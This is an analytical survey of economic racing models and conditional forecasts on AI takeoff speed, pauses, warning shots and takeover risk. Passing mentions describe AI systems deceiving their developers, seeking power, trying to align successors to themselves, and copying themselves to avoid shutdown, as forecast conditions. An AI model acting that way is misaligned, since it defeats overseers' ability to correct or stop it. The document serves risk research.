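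In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which supposes "for the sake of example" that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance might fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

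Gan represents this regulation as a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues, and calculates how productive that research would have to be. The pause itself adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. To bring the risk to 40 percent, the research must therefore cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

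The 8.3 percent therefore follows from the illustrative 40 percent. Gan says that these inputs are judgments and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. The 75 percent is also far above the 5 to 10 percent medians that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. The results below describe what would follow if the scenario were right.

Suppose a government promises that the hazard will never exceed 4.9 percent a month and that no capability milestone will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit. Safety research would have to halve it almost six times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the laboratory does nothing else. The halvings would therefore take at least about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 0.57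 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that can keep them. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

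### A pause can come too late

The same model shows when a braking response would help. An extra month of pause reduces cumulative hazard by approximately

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls as the laboratory advances, because there is less danger left to prevent and the current model is more dangerous to live with. If safety research continues at its usual rate during the pause, the value turns negative at month 15.9. If the laboratory moves its capability research compute into safety, it turns negative at month 16.7.

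A year-long pause of the second kind cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent if it begins at the start of takeoff. If governments imposed the same pause after a disaster in month 17, it would increase the total risk, even though it would still make a long takeoff more likely.

This result assumes that people keep using the latest model during the pause, but they could also withdraw it. If developers catch a model trying to align its successor to itself, the AI Futures Project recommends withdrawing the model and considers this better than merely slowing down.

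Restraint also backfires if safety research doesn't work. Gan finds that a rule holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute then raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because it only prolongs exposure to the danger.

### What makes laboratories race

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that the laboratory obeys the regulator. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing laboratories in the same takeoff, each choosing what share of its compute to spend on capability research. When they compete, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. A common rule that maximized their combined payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

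Part of the difference arises because a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three, but each laboratory counts only its own loss. The rest arises because arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize. These better odds add nothing for the industry as a whole, because someone will win the prize anyway.

Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if

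V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. If N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing laboratory accepts a delay only if V is at least 8.3 percent. Under the common rule, the minimum is 0.25 percent. A racing laboratory would refuse a delay that removed 5 percent, although all three would be better off delaying together.

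Gan chose κ so that the laboratories would race at the speed assumed in the scenario. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be to explain an 18-month takeoff, but not whether real competition is that strong. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 percent, no value of κ would make the laboratories choose that speed.

The pace in this model responds to safety as well as to competition. If safety research were 25 percent more productive and the pace did not change, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would raise the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk would be 66 percent. An estimate that held the speed of takeoff fixed would overstate the benefit of better safety research. For similar reasons, Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will slow the race. The accord, a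 set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

### When danger makes firms hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that self-interested firms sometimes restrain themselves without a regulator. Their model has two firms that see each other's progress and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster.

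Suppose this risk is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α when the firm develops AI at full speed and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival does. Safety advances at a fraction g of full speed.

Each firm's profits grow at α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both keep level with safety. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to this growth but also creates a hazard λ. If λ is smaller than the added growth, both firms would rather race, and they can't sustain restraint.

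Even if the rival always races, the leading firm can keep AI safe for a while by slowing down until the rival catches up. Doing so reduces the leader's growth by (1 − g)α. If λ is larger than this loss, the leader will slow down, so perpetual racing cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy.

For example, let α be 40 percent a year, β be 20 percent and g be one half. If the hazard is below 10 percent a year, the firms race. If it is above 20 percent, they do not race forever. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each firm holds back if it expects the other to reciprocate and races if it expects the other to race. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every number in the model and still assign very different probabilities to a fast takeoff.

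In this model, faster safety research encourages restraint. If g rises to three quarters, the thresholds fall to 5 and 10 percent, because firms can then grow almost as quickly without taking risks. In Gan's racing model, by contrast, more productive safety research makes laboratories speed up, because it makes each additional bit of speed less dangerous.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also studies a race in which only development is dangerous. A firm that stops developing can keep earning profits from its existing technology, but it can never restart. Each firm weighs the extra profit from going further against the risk of disaster. For example, a firm that expects its rival to stand still will continue if another month of progress would raise profits by 2 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of disaster. It will stop once that chance reaches 2 percent.

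When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If each firm learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is irrational and would never stop, neither ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is again certain.

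Better monitoring doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can give each firm a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is even faster.

### Why competition can still raise the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in doom.

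Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article about the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, and concludes, "So, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

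This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result, and both could hold in the same industry. Fudenberg and Koh keep the number of firms at two and vary how dangerous the technology is, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary the number of firms. Competition is also dangerous in Gan's racing model, where each laboratory has its own compute instead of a share of a fixed total. In that model, adding a third laboratory raises the risk from 53 to 75 percent.

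The models differ on what a firm can achieve by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static, meaning that each firm decides only once. A firm in that model can't slow down for a month, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Restraint by one firm can prevent a disaster when two firms watch each other closely, but it mostly changes who wins when ten firms have already made their choices.

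Real companies fall in between, since they can adjust their plans every week but don't see everything their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a new model stays hidden until its developer deploys it, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. If the hazard is moderate, restraint breaks down once the delay exceeds some maximum, but if it is high enough, restraint survives any delay.

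Restraint can also be one-sided between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading country that limits its own monthly risk while a less careful follower races. The limit makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the global risk, because it delays the leader late in the takeoff and lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous.

### None of these models continues after a catastrophe

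A model can show how people react to an early harm only if some harms leave them able to react. In all of the models described so far, and in David Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, a catastrophe is either terminal or happens after the game is over.

| Model | Source of danger | How competitors interact | What ends the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, one laboratory | Using AI and advancing it | The rival is only a deadline | Loss of human control, or the end of takeoff |
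| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Using AI and advancing it | Each laboratory picks one constant research share | A catastrophe that destroys every laboratory's stake, or the end of takeoff |
| Fudenberg and Koh, reversible pauses | AI being ahead of safety | Firms respond to each other continuously | A disaster that ends both firms' profits |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stops | Advancing AI | A firm can respond when its rival stops | A disaster that ends both firms' profits |
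| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Too few resources for safety | Firms decide once | AGI, followed by either success or doom |
| Tan | Deploying AI before it is safe | The first to deploy preempts the other | The first deployment |

In most of these models, danger and pace are both endogenous and are linked by firms' foresight. Firms slow down because they expect that going faster could destroy them. The models contain no feedback from early harms, so firms neither slow down nor speed up because something went wrong the year before.

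Modelers can still use these models to learn something about early harms. They can assume that a disaster has changed people's beliefs, enter the new beliefs by hand, and check whether people would then behave differently. Tan's conclusion about warning shots rests on this kind of argument.

### When a warning shot speeds up the race

Two players in Tan's model are close to deploying AGI. If one deploys first, at a cost I, the AGI is aligned with probability p and the player wins a prize worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

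Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same on both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 10, V is 30, D is 50 and p is one half. Leading is then worth 15 − 25 − 10, or −20, and following is worth −25. A player who expects the other to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though both would be better off if nobody did. If a warning shot convinces both players that the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 80 instead of 50, leading is worth −35 and following −40. Leading is still better by 5, so the warning shot lowers both players' expected payoffs without changing the decision to deploy.

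Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The harm from war therefore counts only against striking first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect the follower, because its rival deploys anyway. The size of the catastrophe would matter if waiting meant that nobody deployed. Tan mentions a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, a large enough risk can make cooperation stable.

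To see when a warning shot speeds up the race, let p be the chance of alignment that a player assigns to its own system and q the chance it assigns to the other. It now prefers to lead when

V > [I − D(p − q)] / p

A larger D lowers this threshold if p is greater than q, so the player deploys sooner. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to keep the decision away from a rival it considers less careful than itself. If it considered the rival more careful, a larger D would make it wait.

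Tan considers a warning shot that makes players expect a worse catastrophe. But an accident could just as easily change their estimate of its likelihood, and p and q do not cancel. The following examples use the same formula, with I = 10.

| What the warning shot changes | D | Own system aligned (p) | Rival's system aligned (q) | Prize needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
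| Catastrophe looks worse | 80 | 50% | 40% | 4 |
| Rival looks less safe | 50 | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| Own system looks less safe | 50 | 40% | 40% | 25 |
| Both look half as safe | 50 | 25% | 20% | 30 |

An accident at a rival's laboratory could therefore trigger a rush to deploy, while one at a player's own laboratory has the opposite effect. If both players concluded that nobody knows how to make AGI safe, they would wait for a prize three times as large. Tan's claim that a warning shot leaves the race intact holds for news about how bad a catastrophe would be, but it doesn't cover news about how likely one is.

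Tan allows that a warning shot could lead to restraint in another way, if it were severe enough for governments to change the payoffs. They could penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system or guarantee the runner-up part of the prize. If both players are equally safe, with p at one half and D at 50, a penalty of 100 would raise the threshold from 20 to 120, the level a planner who counted both players' losses would choose. Guaranteeing the runner-up 42 percent of the prize would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, so a real penalty would have to be much smaller than the one in the model.

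### Learning from harm

In other economic models, people find out how dangerous a technology is while they adopt it. Gan cites two examples, one by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) and one by Joshua Gans (2025). In a third, by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever form the learning takes.

The racing models leave out how learning can make the pace of adoption depend on what has gone wrong so far. But this learning counts as feedback from an early harm only if people learn from a harm they survive. They might instead learn from laboratory tests, or from the fact that a terminal catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

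Adding survivable accidents to the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh shows how such feedback could work. Suppose the firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 5 or 25 percent a year. The expected hazard is then 15 percent, in the range where either racing or restraint can be self-sustaining. Suppose also that survivable accidents are as common as terminal ones. Treating the expected hazard as if the firms knew it for certain is a simplification, but it makes the direction of the effect easy to see.

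An accident is five times as likely if the hazard is 25 percent as if it is 5 percent, so after the first accident the firms should put the probability of the higher hazard at five in six. The expected hazard rises to 21.7 percent, just above the level that rules out perpetual racing. The accident thus slows the takeoff without government intervention.

If the firms race and nothing goes wrong, they learn from that too. After two years and nine months without an accident or a disaster, the probability they assign to the higher hazard falls to one in four, and the expected hazard falls to 10 percent. Any more time without an incident pushes the expected hazard below 10 percent, where firms can't sustain restraint. A fast takeoff is therefore more likely in a future with no warning shot than the firms' original beliefs would suggest, even if the technology is as dangerous as they feared.

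Who learns that the hazard is 21.7 percent affects whether anyone slows down. A regulator can impose a lower speed on every company it controls, and two firms that can watch each other might slow down without a regulator. In Tan's race, a player that learns that both systems are dangerous would also wait for a larger prize, but one that learns only that its rival's system is dangerous would hurry.

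## What forecasters say when asked conditionally

Modelers can ask skilled forecasters how people would react to danger, instead of deriving those reactions from incentives as economists do. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another has happened, such as the chance that the United States limits AI training if an AI disaster happens first. With enough conditional forecasts, a modeler could assign a probability to every branch of a scenario tree.

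Between 2022 and 2024, a workshop and two research projects collected dozens of conditional forecasts about AI. They cover how governments might respond to a disaster and how various events would change people's estimates of extinction risk. None of them gives the chance of a fast takeoff with and without an early harm, which is the number the sequential method needs most.

### A workshop built on takeoff scenarios

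In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then calling for a six-month pause in AI development, brought together about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists for two days. The organizers had written four scenarios for 2030 that differed in takeoff speed, polarity, and how well companies and countries cooperated.

In "The Pause Perdures", society decides to stop at roughly the next generation of models. In "Gatekeeper", an international body controls the only superintelligence, and a treaty prevents rivals. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", several competing companies' systems make more and more of the world's decisions, until life gets worse for reasons hardly anyone understands. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses a loosely controlled system to help build better AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

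The participants who worked on the pause scenario included an early harm in which terrorists use AI to hack email accounts and cameras, then blackmail politicians in several countries with a mix of real and faked material. The scandal builds support for a treaty that bans the largest training runs.

Workshop participants estimated how likely a policy would be if some event happened, or how likely a later development would be if a policy were in place. The published results give no probabilities for the four scenarios themselves. Five or six people answered a typical question. Metaculus reports the median answers and warns that they have only "low to moderate resilience", so further thought or new information could easily change them.

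| If this happens | How likely is this? | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate AI catastrophe | US compute restrictions by 2025 | 30% | 10% |
| Compute restrictions | More than ten projects at the frontier in 2030 | 68% | 51% |
| API restrictions | AI agents recursively improve themselves | 67% | 90% |
| API restrictions and model export controls | AI agents recursively improve themselves | 60% | 90% |

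Compute restrictions limit how much computing power a developer can use to train a model. API restrictions would stop a language model from using its own API, the interface through which other software uses the model. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release models above a certain capability. "Recursively improve" here means only that the agent improves its wrapper, the software around a language model that lets it plan and use tools. The model itself can stay the same.

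A "moderate catastrophe" could also be much milder than it sounds. Any AI disaster counted if it led a senior official of the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom to express concern publicly. Participants gave one an 80 percent chance of happening by 2030, compared with 2 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. By their estimates, a moderate catastrophe triples the chance of compute restrictions, but restrictions remain unlikely.

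### From harm to policy to takeoff

Forecasts like these could measure feedback if they fitted together. Let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities of a policy with and without an early harm, and b₁ and b₀ the probabilities of a fast takeoff with and without that policy. If the harm affects takeoff only through the policy, it changes the probability of fast takeoff by

(a₁ − a₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

The workshop's best-known forecasts can't be reliably combined to estimate how a catastrophe would affect the chance of recursive self-improvement, because they concern different policies and dates. Forecasters put the chance of compute restrictions by 2025 at 30 percent with a catastrophe and 10 percent without one. They put the chance of recursive self-improvement at 67 percent with API restrictions by 2027 and 90 percent without them. Treating the two policies as the same would imply that a catastrophe lowers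 the chance of recursive self-improvement by 4.6 percentage points, from 87.7 to 83.1 percent, but a government could easily adopt one policy without the other. Recursive self-improvement also need not mean a fast takeoff, since an agent could improve its own wrapper many times without starting one.

Completing this chain would require an estimate of how likely API restrictions are after a catastrophe. Participants estimated only the overall chance of restrictions, 7 percent, which implies an 88.4 percent probability of recursive self-improvement. Even if a catastrophe made restrictions certain, it would lower that probability by at most about 21 percentage points.

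Two of the forecasts involve compute restrictions, so they come closer to forming a chain. A catastrophe would raise the chance of a crowded frontier from 52.7 to 56.1 percent, a small shift toward a multipolar takeoff, because companies that can't race ahead on computing power are easier to catch. Participants thought any extra racing would probably matter less than the slower progress. The frontier estimates may be unreliable, though. The median answer for the number of projects close to the first transformative AI was four, which is hard to reconcile with a 51 percent chance of more than ten in 2030.

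The formula also assumes that a harm affects takeoff only by changing the chance of compute restrictions. But a disaster might frighten off investors or start a military race, with or without restrictions. It could also change how well a policy works, since regulators might enforce a law more strictly if it was passed after thousands of deaths. Forecasters would therefore have to estimate the chance of fast takeoff for each combination of harm and policy.

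API restrictions alone might reduce the chance of recursive self-improvement far less than the forecasts suggest. Participants put that chance at 90 percent without any restrictions and 67 percent with API restrictions, but most futures with API restrictions also have export controls. Participants gave API restrictions a 7 percent chance and the combination of both a 5 percent chance, so five of every seven futures with API restrictions have export controls too. Recursive self-improvement has a 60 percent chance in those five. For the average across all seven to be 67 percent, the chance in the other two must be about 85 percent, close to the 90 percent without any restrictions. This estimate is rough because medians from small groups don't combine exactly.

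### How the workshop's forecasts have turned out

Five of the workshop's forecasts now have reasonably clear outcomes.

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| US compute restrictions by 2025 | 10% or 30% | No |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes |
| An open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
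| The US president publicly opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | No |

The reporting requirement came within months, in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Meta released an open model comparable to GPT-4 in July 2024.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. These five forecasts score 0.24 with the 10 percent figure for compute restrictions and 0.26 with the 30 percent figure. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25. Five questions are far too few to judge the group, and more than half of the total error comes from the reporting requirement. Still, the largest error was on a policy question, and the policy came without anything like the disaster that participants expected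 to make such policies more likely.

The two forecasts for compute restrictions are harder to score, because people can dispute whether anything before 2025 counted as a moderate catastrophe. If nothing did, the 10 percent forecast did well and the 30 percent forecast can never be tested. If something did, the reverse is true. Either way, the outcome can't show whether a catastrophe would have raised the chance by 20 points, because only one of the two histories happened. Testing forecasters on this would require many similar questions, to check whether events they give a 30 percent chance after a disaster follow about 30 percent of disasters.

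Agents that improve their own wrappers already exist. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, repeatedly rewrote its own agent software and raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 20 to 50 percent without changing its underlying language model. This fits the 90 percent forecast, since no API restrictions were in place. It also supports treating wrapper improvement as a poor substitute for fast takeoff.

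Participants also gave a 50 percent chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Whether this promise counts depends on how much a commitment must require companies to give up.

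### Asking experts which events matter

The workshop's organizers and specialists had policy in mind when they chose which events to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the events that would most change people's estimates of extinction risk. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, usually for about an hour, and asked each one to name early signs that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

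Detailed forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken too long, so the team selected a small set for two groups. One group was eight superforecasters, who put extinction risk at 0.25 percent on average, and the other was 11 experts worried about AI, who averaged 16.8 percent. Each expert saw only some of the questions, so each question got four to six expert answers. McCaslin and colleagues caution that neither group is likely to be representative.

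For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event, P(C), and the chance of extinction if it happened, P(U | C). They had already given an overall chance of extinction, P(U). The survey then checked whether the numbers were compatible:

P(U) ≥ P(C) × P(U | C)

For example, someone who gives a warning shot a 20 percent chance, and extinction a 10 percent chance if the warning shot happens, must put the overall risk of extinction at 2 percent or more. The survey asked participants to revise answers that broke this rule. This check catches contradictions, but consistent answers can still be badly wrong.

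The next table shows how several events would multiply the two groups' estimates of extinction risk. A value of 2 means the risk would double.

| Event | Concerned experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| "Administrative disempowerment" warning shot by 2030 | 1.9 | 13 |
| Deceptive behavior by a leading lab's AI, found after a costly incident, by 2030 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Shutdown of an expensive AI that sought power, by 2050 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
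| Over a million unintended deaths and an ineffective response, by 2050 | no forecast | 23 |
| AI arms race with a multipolar result, by 2030 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Administrative disempowerment means that AI systems keep many people from using their money, voting, moving around, going online, or getting certain homes or jobs. It would happen, for example, if AI prevented 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

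The superforecasters' average multiplier of 13 comes almost entirely from one person, who would raise the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent. The other seven had an average multiplier of about 1 (three of them wouldn't change their estimates at all), so the overall average is (100 + 7) / 8, or about 13. The unusual answer is still coherent. That person gave the warning shot only a 0.5 percent chance, so futures that include it contribute 0.5 percent of 10 percent, or 0.05 percent, which is half of that person's total extinction risk.

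The question about a million deaths is the most informative about feedback, because its condition includes the world's response. It requires a panel of experts to conclude that the response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The multiplier of 23, which also depends heavily on one person, therefore applies to a disaster followed by an ineffective response. Estimating the effect of the disaster itself would also require the same forecast for the case where the response is effective, and the probability of that case.

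Both groups thought a multipolar arms race would make almost no difference to extinction risk. If polarity doesn't affect the risk, a disaster that changes polarity doesn't change the total risk by that route. But the question is too loose to establish that polarity doesn't matter. Its definition of a race includes very high private investment without a dominant company, even if governments are not involved, and the question doesn't distinguish fast takeoffs from slow ones.

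### Sixteen possible histories

Forecasts about one event at a time can't show how events interact. McCaslin and colleagues therefore gave seven of the superforecasters a longer exercise with four events:

- an administrative disempowerment warning shot by 2030
- a panel of experts concluding by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at relatively low cost
- over a million unintended deaths from AI by 2050, with an ineffective response
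- the shutdown of an expensive, power-seeking AI by 2050

Each event either happens or doesn't, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible combinations. The superforecasters gave each combination a probability, making sure that the 16 added up to 100 percent, and then estimated the chance of extinction in each. Multiplying and adding gives the overall risk:

R = Σₑ P(e) × r(e)

This is the sequential method without the takeoff scenarios. It is the closest any of these projects came to a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of events. Such a distribution can show, for instance, how much a warning shot by 2030 changes the chance of a million deaths by 2050.

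The superforecasters' combined estimate of extinction risk was 0.94 percent. It rose to about 10 percent, or 10.7 times as high, if all four events happened and fell to about 0.3 percent if none did. The combination of feasible pathogens and a million deaths had a probability of 2.8 percent and raised the risk to 6.2 percent. Adding a fast takeoff and an enforced pause to the events would make the exercise far more useful for modeling feedback, but would increase the number of combinations to 64.

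The 0.94 percent is nearly four times the 0.25 percent from the earlier survey. Two people raised their estimates, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the two may have been reacting to events in the months between the surveys, or to thinking through the combinations.

These two changes cannot account for the whole increase. Eight estimates averaging 0.25 percent add up to 2 percent. The two revisions add 3.5 points, so the new total is at most 5.5 percent, an average of about 0.8 percent across the seven people.

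The rest probably comes from how the team combined the answers. They averaged the probabilities of each combination across people, averaged the extinction risks separately, and then multiplied the two averages. This overstates the total if people who consider an event unlikely also consider it especially dangerous.

The superforecaster with the hundredfold update shows how large this effect can be. In the main survey, that person's 10 percent risk after the warning shot added 1.25 points to the eight-person average. Multiplying this by the group's average probability for the warning shot, 16 percent, gives 0.2 points of extinction risk. But the person gave the warning shot only a 0.5 percent chance, so the correct contribution to the group's average is about 0.006 points. Calculating each person's total risk first, then averaging the totals, avoids this problem.

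### A risk estimate that fell after two disasters

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" group had 11 experts, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent. The "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts, with a median of 0.1 percent. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median was 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics.

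One question was about "escalating warning shots" by 2030. In the first event, AI would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. Within three years, a second event would kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. Participants spent about ten minutes on this question and later returned to it for about an hour.

| Group and time spent | Chance of both disasters | Existential risk if they happen | Existential risk otherwise |
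|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| Concerned, one hour | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| Skeptics, ten minutes | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Skeptics, one hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

After an hour's thought, the typical concerned participant regarded two deadly disasters as a good sign, but the group disagreed widely. One member put the existential risk after the disasters at 6 percent and another at 90 percent. Skeptics became more worried when they spent longer on the question. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics generally expected AI to do little harm by 2030 and society to respond well to early problems, so escalating disasters would prove them wrong about both.

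The concerned group's median forecast was 32 percent if a single warning shot happened, defined as more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and 22 percent if it didn't. For an enforced international pause of at least six months, the median was lower if it happened (9 percent) than if it didn't (22 percent). All of these were ten-minute forecasts.

A modeler would also need the chance of a pause after a warning shot, which participants did not estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Rosenberg and colleagues ran the project, acknowledges that it doesn't know how the events are correlated or how people would react to several at once. Suppose a warning shot raised the chance of a pause from 5 to 40 percent. Multiplying the 35-point increase by the 13-point difference in risk would give a reduction in existential risk of about 4.5 points. But this is correct only if the pause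 itself causes the whole 13-point difference. Countries that can agree on a pause and enforce it might also be better at handling AI in other ways.

People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates. Yet six of them lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six cited increased attention to AI risk from policymakers or the public as a reason. One of them lowered their estimate from 60 to 30 percent.

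### Evidence and cause

A disaster can show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it can also make the future safer by prompting them to act. A conditional forecast combines both effects. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants took everything into account, including what an event would reveal about the world, rather than isolating what it would cause.

Statisticians write the ordinary conditional probability as P(catastrophe | disaster). They write P(catastrophe | do(disaster)) for the probability of catastrophe if someone could make a disaster happen without changing anything that came before it. In an invented example that shows how much the two can differ, AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to align, and nobody knows which.

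| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early disaster | 40% | 5% |
| Takeover risk without a disaster | 50% | 5% |
| Takeover risk after a disaster | 30% | 3% |

In both cases, a disaster leads to restraint that cuts the takeover risk by 40 percent. But disasters are eight times as likely if alignment is hard, so a forecaster who learns of one should raise the probability that alignment is hard from 50 to 89 percent. The takeover risk is then 27 percent. If no disaster happens, that probability falls to 39 percent, and the takeover risk is 22.4 percent.

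A forecaster would therefore be right to say that takeover risk is higher after a disaster, even though the disaster always makes takeover less likely. Causing a disaster in every future would put takeover risk at 16.5 percent, and preventing one in every future would put it at 27.5 percent. Governments could get the same benefit by showing restraint without waiting for a disaster.

The ordinary conditional forecasts are enough to calculate the total takeover risk. Disasters happen in 22.5 percent of futures, and 0.225 × 27 + 0.775 × 22.4 gives the correct total of 23.5 percent. But the forecasts would mislead a government that took them as causal. It would expect preventing disasters to lower the takeover risk from 23.5 to 22.4 percent, when prevention would actually raise the risk to 27.5 percent unless governments found another reason for restraint.

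This may help explain why the concerned group disagreed so much about escalating warning shots. Two people who agreed about everything else could give very different numbers, with a high one from the person who thought mainly about what the disasters would reveal and a low one from the person who thought mainly about the response.

Another question in the project produced a similar split. It asked whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points if evaluators did find this, but one would lower theirs from 60 to 3 percent. That participant thought evaluators would be unlikely to test for these abilities so openly, and that a system that demonstrated them without doing real harm would probably be aligned. The estimate would fall because the result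 showed that the system was probably safe already, not because the test had made it safer.

Participants also disagreed about how a fast takeoff would affect existential risk. The project's question closest to takeoff speed was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Ten participants would raise their risk estimates if it did, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. One concerned participant put the risk at 60 percent with such growth and 14 percent without it, reasoning that the same powerful AI could produce both growth and catastrophe. Another put it at 1 percent with the growth and 20 percent without it. Because the question excluded output from AI that humans did not control, this participant reasoned that rapid growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

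Using the 1 percent as r(s), the risk in a fast takeoff, would greatly understate that risk. The 1 percent applies to people who have already come through explosive growth with their AI under control, while r(s) has to include the chance that they lose control during that growth.

Better questions could separate evidence from cause. Forecasters could first estimate the probability that alignment is hard, then estimate the chance of a disaster and the later risk both if it is hard and if it isn't, as in the table. They could also compare two futures that are identical until an attack, which succeeds in one and fails by luck in the other. This would hold the danger of the technology fixed, so any difference in later risk would come from the attack's outcome and people's response to it.

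### A market on warning shots

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and the price gives a rough probability. On the play-money market Manifold, people bet on the question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, meaning a single event that would cause several major AI organizations to put much more effort into alignment. The market's probability was 16 percent in April 2025 and 18 percent that December.

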